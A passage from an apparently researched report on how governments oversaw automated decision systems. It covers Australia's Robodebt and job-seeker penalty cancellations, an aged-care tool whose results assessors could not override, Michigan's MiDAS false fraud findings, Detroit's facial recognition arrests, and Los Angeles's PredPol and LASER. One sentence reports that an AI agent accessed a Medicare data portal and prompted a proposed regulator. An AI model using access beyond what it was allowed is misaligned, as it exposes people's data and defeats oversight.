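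Ministers approved the scheme in 2015 and the automated version began in 2016. The software raised about 20,000 debts a week, up from about 20,000 a year when officials calculated them by hand. In November 2019 the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. By then it had produced 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion. Carney puts the total at $2.4 billion after a further class action settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. The government had expected to save $4.7 billion. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*, the scheme cost more than half a billion dollars before refunds.

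### The checks Australia already had

Australia already had oversight when Robodebt began. People could challenge a debt before a free tribunal, and a national ombudsman could investigate the agencies. Carney's account of why neither stopped the scheme matters for judging the later reforms, because most of them try to repair these two institutions.

Only about one in 2,000 of the debts, or roughly 400, reached the tribunal. People first had to go through internal reviews, and officials often delayed the formal decision people needed before they could appeal. The tribunal ruled against the scheme about 210 times, but it heard these cases in private and did not publish its reasons. The government accepted these individual losses and continued to pursue the other debts. It never appealed, because an appeal would have led to a public ruling that could have ended the whole scheme.

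The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 but did not use its strongest powers, and it left its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a former deputy secretary of the social services department had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, according to Kate Chaney MP's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

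### What the Royal Commission led to

A Royal Commission reported on the scheme on 7 July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. Two dealt with automation across the whole government. The Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions (Recommendation 17.1) and a body to monitor and audit them (Recommendation 17.2).

In November 2023 the government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and set aside $22.1 million over four years to carry them out, according to the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*. But for recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 it promised only to "consider" a framework and an auditing body, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported at the time. It also refused to end the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. Carney points out that officials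 could therefore still keep the workings of a future scheme secret by confining them to cabinet papers.

| Reform | Position in early December 2026 | Use since Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| More money and powers for the Ombudsman | Funding from 2023, new powers from 2025 | Two reports on job seekers' penalties and an aged-care investigation |
| Administrative Review Tribunal | Operating since October 2024 | Referred its first systemic problem in December 2024 |
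| Administrative Review Council | Revived in 2024 | Declined to inquire into that referral |
| Legal framework (17.1) | No law, promised again in July 2026 | None |
| Body to audit automated decisions (17.2) | Does not exist | None |

The new tribunal fixes some weaknesses of the old one. It can publish important welfare rulings, and its president must tell ministers, departments or the Council about problems that affect many people. Departments then have three months to report to the Council on what they have done.

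The first referral was about a fault very similar to Robodebt's. In 2024 a panel of the old tribunal found that officials had not allocated a person's earnings to the correct fortnights. The government suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly quickly, and the new tribunal referred the wider problem in December. The Council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry. This is still an improvement on Robodebt, when officials lost hundreds of cases and continued the scheme. But the tribunal can only refer problems that reach it, and nothing suggests that many more people now appeal.

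### One word in a 2022 law

The Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system for penalising job seekers, was a harder test for Australian oversight. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) details what went wrong.

Australians on unemployment benefits have to attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks. They can get a demerit for failing to do so without a valid reason, and people with enough demerits enter a "penalty zone". The third penalty there is cancellation, after which they go at least four weeks without payment and have to reapply. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, decides the penalties.

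The law used to state that the government "must" apply the penalty if someone in this position had no reasonable excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may" from 8 April 2022, so an official then had to consider whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was the right response. Cancellation might not be right, for example, for someone who missed a morning appointment but came in later that day.

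Nobody changed the software, so it kept cancelling payments automatically, as it had since 2018, whenever an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse. The officials did not consider the second question either. This continued until 4 July 2024 and led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) adds that 46 percent of those people were First Nations people, who made up 16 percent of those using the employment service.

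The mistake began while DEWR was preparing the law. Its policy staff wanted the law to fit existing practice better and assumed the department's lawyers understood how much of that practice was automated. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021 Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to discuss the bill. After a meeting, DEWR wrote that it expected no changes to processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

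The law took effect more than two years after the court ruling on Robodebt. Advocacy groups had also warned the parliamentary inquiry into the bill about automating these decisions. The two agencies knew the general danger well, but nobody was responsible for comparing the new wording with the code.

### Why quality checks did not find the fault

DEWR reviewed demerits and penalties, trained decision-makers and tested its software before each release. Services Australia had a system for checking whether decisions followed law and policy, and in 2021 it set up a team to investigate cases where a customer had suffered serious harm.

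These checks could find software that departed from the department's own rules, and DEWR's staff discovered five other errors this way between 2020 and 2024. They identified the first in April 2020 and a second in June 2021, but did not release fixes until August and September 2023. The two errors kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. The fixes then caused a third error, which affected 73 people.

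The unlawful cancellations were different because the software correctly followed the department's rules, but those rules were out of date. Neither a tester who compared the software with the rules nor a reviewer who assumed that automatic cancellation was legal would have found the fault. To find it, someone had to compare the rules with the Act, just as the Dutch inspectors had to compare the OxRec software with the original research.

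### Ten months to stop

DEWR's external lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising on a separate issue. That was two months after the Royal Commission reported, but the Ombudsman's account gives no sign that anyone was looking for such faults. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning.

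The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepts that it is unclear whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations immediately in September. But by March the department knew enough to act, and by continuing it left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. It made no public announcement when it did stop, and it waited until 27 November to brief the Ombudsman, whose office might have been receiving complaints from the people affected.

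By 1 December 2025 the agencies had repaid 604 people an average of about $1,445 each, a small sum for the government but a large one for the people who lost it. The Ombudsman's second report still found the compensation process unfair, because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove the losses the government's mistake had caused them.

The number of people affected may also be much larger than 964, which covers only one type of cancellation. A separate rule lets the government cancel someone's payments if they do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. The second report noted concerns about those decisions too, and cited an analysis in *The Guardian* that estimated more than 300,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman did not examine that figure.

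### The safeguard that Robodebt delayed

When parliament changed "must" to "may", it also ordered DEWR's secretary, its top official, to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a binding set of rules on fairness, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility in employment services. By August 2025, more than three years later, there was still no framework.

DEWR had drafted the framework and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023. After the Royal Commission reported, the secretary postponed it so that it would be consistent with the government-wide rules on automation that the commission had recommended. The government has not issued those rules, so the response to Robodebt has delayed a safeguard that parliament had already required. The Ombudsman rightly rejected the department's reasoning, since the secretary could have issued the framework and revised it later.

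It is less certain that the framework would have prevented the unlawful cancellations. The Ombudsman thinks it could have reduced the risk, because the draft required quality checks on the design of automated processes. But DEWR said that the draft mostly put existing protections into law, and those protections had failed to detect the fault. To make a difference, the framework would have needed to require that someone check the software against the legislation whenever either changed.

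DEWR published a new draft on 31 August 2026 and took comments until 28 September. It hopes to bring the framework into force in 2027, with a public monitoring register updated every year, according to its *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines*.

In the meantime, the government has started to bring back the penalties. On 26 October 2026 it resumed cancellations for people who do not get back in touch within four weeks, and suspensions for refusing work. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's current secretary, Duggan (2026), had made this conditional on successful testing. The department expects the remaining penalties, including the type that was unlawful from 2022, to resume in early 2027, with officials considering each person's circumstances. Putting people back into these decisions is sensible. But DEWR has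 restarted some cancellations before issuing the framework that parliament required in 2022, and in June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte found that it could not vouch for the computer system's decisions because the system was too unstable.

### How much credit the Ombudsman deserves

DEWR stopped the unlawful cancellations before telling the Ombudsman, who had not discovered them independently. The 2025 law that gave the Ombudsman's office new powers came too late to explain either event, so this case does not prove that a stronger watchdog now catches bad systems early. The law requires officials to assist the Ombudsman and widens access to agency records, which may help future investigations.

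The Ombudsman's office made a large difference to what happened next. It had kept its legal doubts about Robodebt private in 2017, but in 2025 it stated publicly that two agencies had broken the law and that a department head had failed to carry out a duty set by parliament. It cited the Royal Commission's findings as one reason for investigating. DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the first report and has kept the unlawful type of cancellation on hold ever since. In December 2025 the government funded human decision-makers and a new compensation process. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) links these changes to the Ombudsman's reports and two other reviews.

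Carney notes that the new tribunal did not detect the fault or refer it to anyone. But it opened three months after the main cancellations had stopped, so the old tribunal is more to blame for missing them.

Robodebt seems to have made Australian agencies more willing to stop an unlawful system and the Ombudsman more willing to criticise them. Governments do not always stop a system after adverse findings. Carney contrasts Australia with Britain, where the government refused to redesign Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, after similar findings about how it counted earnings, because rebuilding the system would have cost too much. But the two Australian agencies were no better at noticing that a system was unlawful, which was meant to be the job of the missing framework and audit body.

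### Who admits to automating decisions

An audit body would first need to know which systems exist. The Netherlands has an incomplete public register, but Australia has no equivalent for automated decisions.

In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a review of the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them. None had published a policy on how it used the technology. Some of the agencies that did not disclose automation may not have been using it, so the review cannot show how much went undisclosed. The commissioner's main complaint was that the public could not tell which agencies were automating decisions.

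From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations to state in their privacy policies if they use computer programs and personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. Carney expects this to reveal that a system exists but not how it works. Under that rule alone, a Robodebt recipient might have learned that a computer had calculated the debt without learning that it had averaged their income.

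### The tool that assessors could not override

While the government was still considering a framework, it introduced another automated system, this time in aged care. The Integrated Assessment Tool helps decide how much support older people get to live at home. An assessor visits the person and enters details of their health, mobility and circumstances, and an algorithm assigns a level of funding. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had to use the tool and have been unable to change its result, even if they think it is wrong.

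This was a deliberate choice. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That was within about a year of the Royal Commission's report, which had identified the removal of people from the process as a key cause of Robodebt's harm. Aged Care Guide (2026) reported that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction.

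By June 2026 people had requested reviews of 989 of the tool's decisions, compared with 170 requests in all of 2024–25 under the previous arrangements, according to HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site. iTnews reported a lower figure of 834 from the Senate inquiry. The rise could partly reflect a change in the number of assessments, so the review outcomes are more informative. Aged Care Guide reported that officials had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while 215 other requests had been withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. Officials therefore changed 59 percent of the decisions they reconsidered. The tool's overall error rate is probably much lower, because people who request a review are more likely to have a good case. An assessor with the power to override the tool might have corrected those 132 decisions immediately.

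The Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026, about five months after the tool became compulsory. It acted sooner than it had on the job seekers' penalties, and it responded to complaints without waiting for a department to admit a problem. But according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026), the office was examining complaints from families, assessors and advocacy groups, not directly investigating the algorithm. It may therefore miss any fault in how the tool weighs a person's needs.

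The health department first responded by letting assessors reopen an assessment and edit the information they had entered, The Medical Republic reported in *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. This helps if the form contains a mistake. If the information is correct and the result is still unreasonable, the assessor can change the result only by altering accurate answers, which would also corrupt the data needed to audit the tool.

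In early July, senators from several parties voted for a bill to restore the override. The government later agreed to a narrower fix that applies only to "clearly incorrect" results, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Chaney is a critic of the government and is promoting a competing bill, but her description points to a practical problem, because an assessor may be confident that someone needs more help without being able to call the tool's answer clearly wrong.

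Carney tests the post-Robodebt reforms by imagining a scheme that is legal but otherwise identical to Robodebt. The courts could not stop such a scheme, so other checks would have to. The aged-care tool is a fairly close example, since critics object mainly that it is inaccurate and rigid. Complaints, journalists and senators forced the government to change it, but only after older people had lived with the results for months. Aged care also attracts far more political sympathy than unemployment benefits do.

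### The promised framework

In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies, one of five new priorities for AI safety. The government had said in November 2023 that it would consider something similar, and the Attorney-General's Department had already consulted on the idea in November 2024.

On 7 September Chaney introduced a private member's bill to carry out recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. Agencies would have to disclose where they automate decisions, assess the risks and explain the results to the people affected. People would have a right to a quick review, and officials would have to be able to override high-risk decisions. The bill would also generally stop agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency)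 Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks parliament. That rule directly addresses the fault in the job seekers' system. By late November the bill had made no recorded progress since its introduction, and an independent MP's bill has little chance without government support.

The government has moved in the opposite direction on disability support. Its 2026 bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme allows computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Parliament passed the bill in August (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore?*). In a LinkedIn post quoted by iTnews, former human rights commissioner Ed Santow wrote that the bill needed much better safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review.

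It would also remove the legal problem that halted the job seekers' penalties. Under such a law, a computer could make the whole decision, including the part that requires judgement, and a lawyer checking the software against the Act might find nothing wrong.

In November 2026 the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human direction, accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The regulator could do some of the work the Royal Commission intended for its audit body, but that depends largely on which systems it covers. If it oversees only AI, it could miss systems like Robodebt, which divided a year's income by the number of fortnights, and the job seekers' system, which followed a fixed rule.

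## Michigan's false fraud findings and Detroit's wrongful arrests

Much of the oversight that followed Michigan's scandals came from lawsuits, whereas in the Netherlands and Australia most of it came from parliaments, ministers and inspectors. People whom Michigan's unemployment agency had falsely accused of fraud won money from the state. A man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested won money and also limits on how police make arrests, which a federal court can enforce until June 2028.

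### How MiDAS made fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in late 2013. The $47 million system decided who qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. State officials said it was designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). MiDAS would approve and pay a claim, then reverse the approval, and the agency would demand the money back as if the claimant had lied. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

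Government Technology reported that from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, MiDAS made fraud findings with no human check, including in cases dating back to 2007. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed some of them in 2016 and found that 93 percent of those were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people in this period, while Bridge Michigan puts the number at 40,000. The agency's figure probably understates the total because it leaves out errors in cases that staff had handled.

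By May 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 of about 28,000 fraud findings in which staff had played a part, and had overturned 47.5 percent of them. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). This made people seem to have earned wages in weeks when they had none, as Robodebt's averaging of annual income did.

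The reversal rate may overstate the error rate, because reviewers overturned these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wage figures. Many employers did not, so some of the people cleared may have been overpaid. But the agency had accused them without proof. Human involvement did not prevent this, because the staff relied on the same averages.

### What the lawsuits changed at the agency

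The most important change in practice came in August 2015, before any court had ruled, when the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings and left the decision to trained staff. It finished reviewing its past findings two years later and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

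Claimants had brought a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2015, arguing that the state had denied them due process by seizing their wages and tax refunds without first giving them a fair chance to contest the accusation. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek money from the state, and that September the legislature set aside $20 million for a settlement (SBAM, *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit*, 2022). The settlement received final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the case began. About 3,000 people share the money (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), an average of under $7,000 each before legal costs. Their lawyer expected all of them to recover more than they had lost.

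The payment helped these claimants but came far too late to affect how the agency used MiDAS. The legislature appropriated the money specially, so the agency may have borne little of the cost. The 2022 ruling could matter more in future, because a Michigan agency that takes people's money without a fair process now risks paying damages.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency faced a second class action, *Saunders*, over repayments it demanded on claims filed since March 2020. The suit ended in 2025 with a $55 million settlement affecting more than 23,000 workers. In *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025), the agency credits the case with inspiring plainer instructions, coaching sessions for claimants and better technology.

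### The auditors and the pandemic

Michigan's Auditor General was already regularly auditing the agency before MiDAS. In 2011 the Auditor General criticised it for missing overpayments and fraud during the recession, with losses of about $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). This may help explain why the agency wanted a system that would find more fraud. The Auditor General's report on MiDAS came out in February 2016, six months after the automatic findings stopped. A second report that April found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. By January 2017 the state had published at least five critical audits of the agency in six years, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The audits thoroughly described what had gone wrong, but there is little sign that they caught the false findings early.

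During the pandemic the agency made the opposite mistake and paid billions of dollars to fraudsters, partly because of limits in MiDAS. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that the system could judge fraud on federal pandemic claims only for a few kinds of issue, such as whether a person was able to work, and not when someone had submitted false documents to qualify for the special pandemic programme. The auditors also found that the agency had not properly checked the backgrounds of more than 5,500 new employees, according to WKAR's *State audit finds unemployment agency practices made it vulnerable to fraud* (2022). In December 2023 they identified more than $245 million in possibly improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes.

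The audits point more to weak programming and staffing than to officials becoming too timid after the scandal to accuse anyone. The agency also kept using automation. From 2020 to late 2022, it opened 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed most of them, partly by using rules in MiDAS, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site. It also set up a fraud bureau, and by the end of 2023 its crackdown had led to 90 convictions and recovered more than $90 million.

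The agency chose the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract. In April 2024 the agency was preparing to introduce the new system in two phases. WCMU (2024) reported that the agency's director, Julia Dale, called this "a high stakes game" because of the earlier false fraud findings. The people buying the new system therefore knew what had gone wrong with the old one. That knowledge helps, but it may be lost when directors leave. A contractual duty to measure how often the system wrongly accuses people would be a better safeguard.

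### From a match to an arrest in Detroit

Detroit's police bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit. The software compares a still image of a suspect with a database of photos, such as mug shots, and returns people who look similar. In 2019 the Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the force, approved rules that allowed officers to treat a match as a lead but never as the sole basis for an arrest.

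These rules left a gap because officers could put the matched person's photo in a line-up and count a witness's pick as a second piece of evidence. The software searches for people who resemble the suspect, so if it finds the wrong person, a witness may well pick that person because of the same resemblance. The line-up therefore tends to repeat the software's mistake rather than catch it.

Robert Williams became a suspect in a 2018 theft from a Shinola shop after facial recognition software returned him as a possible match. Police then showed six photos to a Shinola employee, who picked the one of Williams. The employee had not been there during the theft and had only seen the thief on video.

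Extra layers of approval did little to help in the case of Porcha Woodruff, four years after the rules took effect. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). On 2 February 2023 police ran a search on security footage of a woman linked to a carjacking, and the software returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Woodruff from these, and two colleagues confirmed the choice. The same day, a man caught driving the stolen car told police that the woman in the image was a Facebook friend called Trinidad. The next day the victim picked out an eight-year-old photo of Woodruff.

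A captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the warrant, and officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February. She was eight months pregnant, and the investigating officer saw immediately that she could not be the woman in the video. But the warrant was valid, so Woodruff stayed in custody until 7 p.m. The court did not dismiss the charges until 7 March. Six people had approved a step leading to the arrest, and the last three relied on a line-up that was itself based on the match.

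Woodruff sued the investigating officer and lost in August 2025. The judge found the arrest troubling but ruled that Woodruff had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

### What the Williams settlement requires

Williams sued in 2021 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union and a University of Michigan law clinic. The settlement took effect on 28 June 2024. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) sets out its terms.

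Officers now need reliable evidence beyond a facial recognition match and a line-up before they can arrest anyone or request a warrant. Before the line-up, a supervisor must also confirm that something other than the match connects the person to the crime. The supervisor's check is probably the more useful requirement. In August 2023, soon after Woodruff sued, the police chief had already announced that officers could not put facial recognition images in line-ups (Insurance Journal, 2023). That ban would not have protected Woodruff, because the line-up used a different photo of her from the one the software had found. A supervisor looking for independent evidence might have stopped the line-up, since the court's account mentions none.

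Other terms change how police run photo line-ups. Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view one, which excludes witnesses like the Shinola employee. The officer must show the photos one at a time and must not know which one shows the suspect. These rules apply to all photo line-ups, so they also protect people in cases where police never used facial recognition.

When police ask for a warrant, they must attach a report on the match that lists anything in the image that might make the match unreliable, such as poor light. The report must also give the date of the matching photo and the number of other photos of that person in the database. A prosecutor who saw that the software had matched only one old photo out of several would have a reason to doubt the match.

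Officers who use the technology must receive training on its risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, according to the ACLU's summary (2024). The police also had 180 days to audit past cases in which a match had led to an arrest or warrant, covering searches from February 2017 and arrests up to August 2023. If the only evidence was a match, or a match and a line-up, the police had to tell the prosecutor. The department's own Civil Rights Division carried out the audit. Its staff had not built the software, but they were checking their colleagues' work.

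For four years, the court can enforce all this if one of the parties files a motion. During that time, the police may not weaken the new protections, even with the board's approval.

### Whether Detroit has kept the terms

The clearest change is in how often police use the technology. The table combines police figures with those in BridgeDetroit.

| Year | Searches | Searches that produced a possible match |
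|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | About 69 |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |

Use had already fallen slightly between 2020 and 2023. Stephen Lamoreaux, the department's director of crime data analytics, linked the steep drop to the negotiations. According to the Detroit Board of Police Commissioners' *Draft Minutes* (2025), he said the department had made a "conscious decision" to stop using facial recognition as a first step and had told precincts to try every other lead first. He also credited the training. The low success rate in 2025 might mean examiners had become more cautious or only the hardest cases now reached them, but nine searches are too few to tell.

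Police reported no searches that broke the policy in 2025, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025), and none in 2026 up to mid-February. This is encouraging, but the weekly count covers only improper searches. It leaves out improper line-ups and arrests, which matter more because they harmed the people who sued. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or conviction. Without that data, neither the board nor the public can tell from the numbers whether officers are finding independent evidence first.

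The audit of past cases has been even less use to the public. At the board's meeting in April 2025, a police official said the department had completed it and given the information to the ACLU. The board had not seen it, and a commissioner asked whether it would. A year later the department again confirmed that the audit was complete but did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary. The public therefore does not know how many other people police arrested on the same weak evidence, or whether prosecutors reopened any cases. Prosecutors may have acted on the findings privately, but other police forces cannot learn from the audit without access to it.

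Detroit now runs its searches through the Michigan State Police, whose system is also open to other forces. Detroit police say they include these searches in their monthly reports to the board. The settlement does not bind the other forces, and Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, told BridgeDetroit that similar problems were appearing across the state.

The settlement also does not cover Detroit's other surveillance tools. In April 2025 the city had 566 fixed licence plate readers and 55 police cars equipped with readers, and it was adding more, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025). The department's own policy similarly requires officers to confirm a plate match before they approach a vehicle, but a driver stopped because of a misread plate could not use the Williams settlement to enforce that policy.

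### Money or rules

The five lawsuits had quite different results.

| Case | Money | Rules on future conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Bauserman (MiDAS) | $20 million for about 3,000 people | None reported |
| Saunders (pandemic repayments) | $55 million, affecting over 23,000 people | Some changes in practice |
| Michael Oliver (Detroit) | $110,000 | None reported |
| Williams (Detroit) | $300,000 | Arrests, line-ups, training, audit |
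| Woodruff (Detroit) | None as of August 2025 | None |

Michael Oliver's case is the most useful comparison with Williams's. Detroit police wrongly arrested Oliver in 2019 after facial recognition linked him to the theft of a phone. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* reports that he asked the court to order the police to disclose image quality and error rates, but settled for money. The police must now disclose some of this information. The two cases may have ended differently partly because of who represented each man. The ACLU, which represented Williams, wanted to change policy and could keep a case going for three years to do it. A person who has lost wages or a job often has good reason to take the money.

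A good settlement needs both compensation and conduct rules. Payments repair some of the harm and may make officials more careful, but an agency can pay and carry on as before. Rules can protect people who never sued, and they are often cheap, since asking officers for more evidence before a line-up mainly takes time. But someone has to notice when the rules are broken. A federal judge will not inspect Detroit's line-ups, so the ACLU or Williams would have to learn of a violation and bring it to court.

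### When the court's power ends

Court protection can end abruptly. In *Saunders*, the judge had paused the collection of certain overpayments while the case continued, but he told the agency to end the pause the same week he approved the settlement in May 2025.

Detroit's rules will not lapse on 28 June 2028, because they are part of the police manual and changing them requires the board's approval. But on that date the court will lose its power to enforce the settlement, the training obligation will expire, and the police will again be free to propose weaker rules. The current board seems unlikely to approve them. One commissioner told BridgeDetroit that the technology should be a last resort, and another applauded the police for using it less. A later board might approve weaker rules, especially after a rise in violent crime.

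If it did, the ordinary law might not offer much protection. Woodruff lost her case although the evidence against her was largely a match and a line-up, so a court could rule that a similar mistaken arrest after 2028 was lawful. A state law with the same requirements would last longer and apply to every police force in Michigan. At least 15 states already restrict or regulate the technology. In the meantime, the board could ask the police to publish the audit and start counting arrests that follow a match, so that it has some evidence when the court's role ends.

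## Predictive policing in Los Angeles and Durham

Detroit's police kept facial recognition and accepted limits on how they use it. Police in Los Angeles and in Durham, in north-east England, had given up their predictive tools by the end of 2020. An inspector had audited the Los Angeles tools shortly before the police dropped them, and people involved with the Durham tool had written a checklist that any force could apply to any algorithm.

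### How PredPol picked places

PredPol was commercial software that forecast where crime would happen over the next 12 hours. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) first used it in 2011, and by 2019 officers across the city could use it to predict thefts of and from vehicles. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes how it worked. (The commission is the civilian board that oversees the department, and the Inspector General investigates for it.)

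The software analysed ten years of crime reports, using the type, place, date and time of each crime and nothing about individuals. Twice a day it drew boxes on a map around the places at highest risk. BuzzFeed News reported that each box was 500 feet by 500 feet (a little over two hectares). Officers drove to the boxes between calls so that people would see them there.

In the version of the method researchers tested in a field trial, each box has a background crime rate, and every new crime adds a boost that fades with time. A box with three car thefts last week can therefore outrank one with more thefts over ten years but none recently.

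The trial compared the software with human crime analysts in three areas of Los Angeles and two districts of Kent, in England. Crime was almost twice as likely in the places the algorithm chose as in those the analysts chose. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the algorithm cut expected crime by 7.4 percent, twice the reduction from patrols that followed the analysts. PredPol's founders were among the researchers, but a randomised trial is still fairly strong evidence. A second study of the same trial found no significant difference in the share of arrests involving minorities. This does not answer the objection that the software sends more police to neighbourhoods that already have plenty.

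### How LASER scored people

LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) was the department's own programme, designed with a research firm and funded mainly by about $900,000 in federal grants. It began in one area in 2011 and had reached 16 of the city's 21 areas by 2018. One part mapped gun crime and sent patrols to the worst clusters, called LASER zones, while the other, the Chronic Offender Program, ranked people.

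Under the rules from 2017, analysts read arrest reports and the cards officers fill in after stopping someone, chose people to look into, and gave each of them points.

| Reason | Points |
|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 |
| Each arrest for a violent crime in the last two years | 5 |
| Each incident involving a gun in the last two years | 5 |
| Each "quality police contact" in the last two years | 1 |

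The 12 people with the highest scores in an area went on its list. Officers could then write to them, check that they were following their parole conditions, or knock on their doors. The scores were simple enough to work out on paper, although a data platform from Palantir gathered the records.

Under these weights, a gang member on probation with five police contacts would score 15 without ever having been arrested for violence, while someone with two arrests for violence and nothing else would score 10. Being on the list could also raise a person's score, because officers were supposed to look for people on it and each contact could add a point. Staff told the inspectors that only contacts linked to a gun incident counted, but no document defined the term.

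In practice, many officers ignored the rules. Of the eight areas the inspectors visited, two did not use the points, and five took informal suggestions from officers. The database held 637 people, 112 of whom had no points. Among those with a detailed score, 44 percent had at most one arrest for violence.

The active list was 53 percent Latino and 31 percent Black, close to the proportions among people the LAPD had arrested for serious violent crimes. This is limited reassurance, since the same department made the arrests. The inspectors had to look up each person's race because the database did not record it.

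### Why nobody could tell whether the tools worked

Both programmes relied on visible police to deter crime, so an evaluator would need to know how long officers had spent in each place. The department's records of that time were unreliable.

In 2018 the system logged 138,498 police hours in LASER zones, but 51 percent of them came from cars that were parked and out of service. Three of the zones contained a police building, and cars parked there may have contributed up to a third of the total. The department argued that even an empty police car can deter crime. That is plausible for a car on a shopping street, but much less so for one parked at a police building.

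The department had two records of the time officers spent in PredPol's boxes, one from codes that officers typed in and one from GPS. In the Devonshire area, the codes gave 3,877 hours for the year and GPS gave 901, while in the Harbor area the codes gave 9 hours and GPS gave 373. The inspectors decided not to analyse PredPol's effect on crime any further, but found that about 74 percent of visits to its boxes in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, so many officers were probably driving past.

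Even with accurate hours, the inspectors could not have determined whether LASER reduced crime, because they could not separate its effect from other influences on crime and each area was running a different version of the programme. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5 percent in LASER zones and by 4 percent in the rest of the same areas. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven areas and the same or worse in six. The only earlier evaluations came from the firm that had helped design LASER, and they covered a single area, where homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012.

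After about eight years of use, the department could not show that either programme was reducing crime, and the auditors could not determine this either because nobody had collected the necessary data. The auditors asked for written rules approved by the commission, a way for people to appeal against being listed, regularly published figures and independent evaluations, but they did not recommend ending the programmes.

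### How the programmes ended

The department had stopped issuing the lists of people in August 2018, soon after a public meeting about them, but the public did not learn this until March 2019. LASER as a whole ended the following month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). A spokesman said the data had been "inconsistent". The day before the decision, police chief Michel Moore had told the commission that data-driven programmes had produced the lowest crime rates in years.

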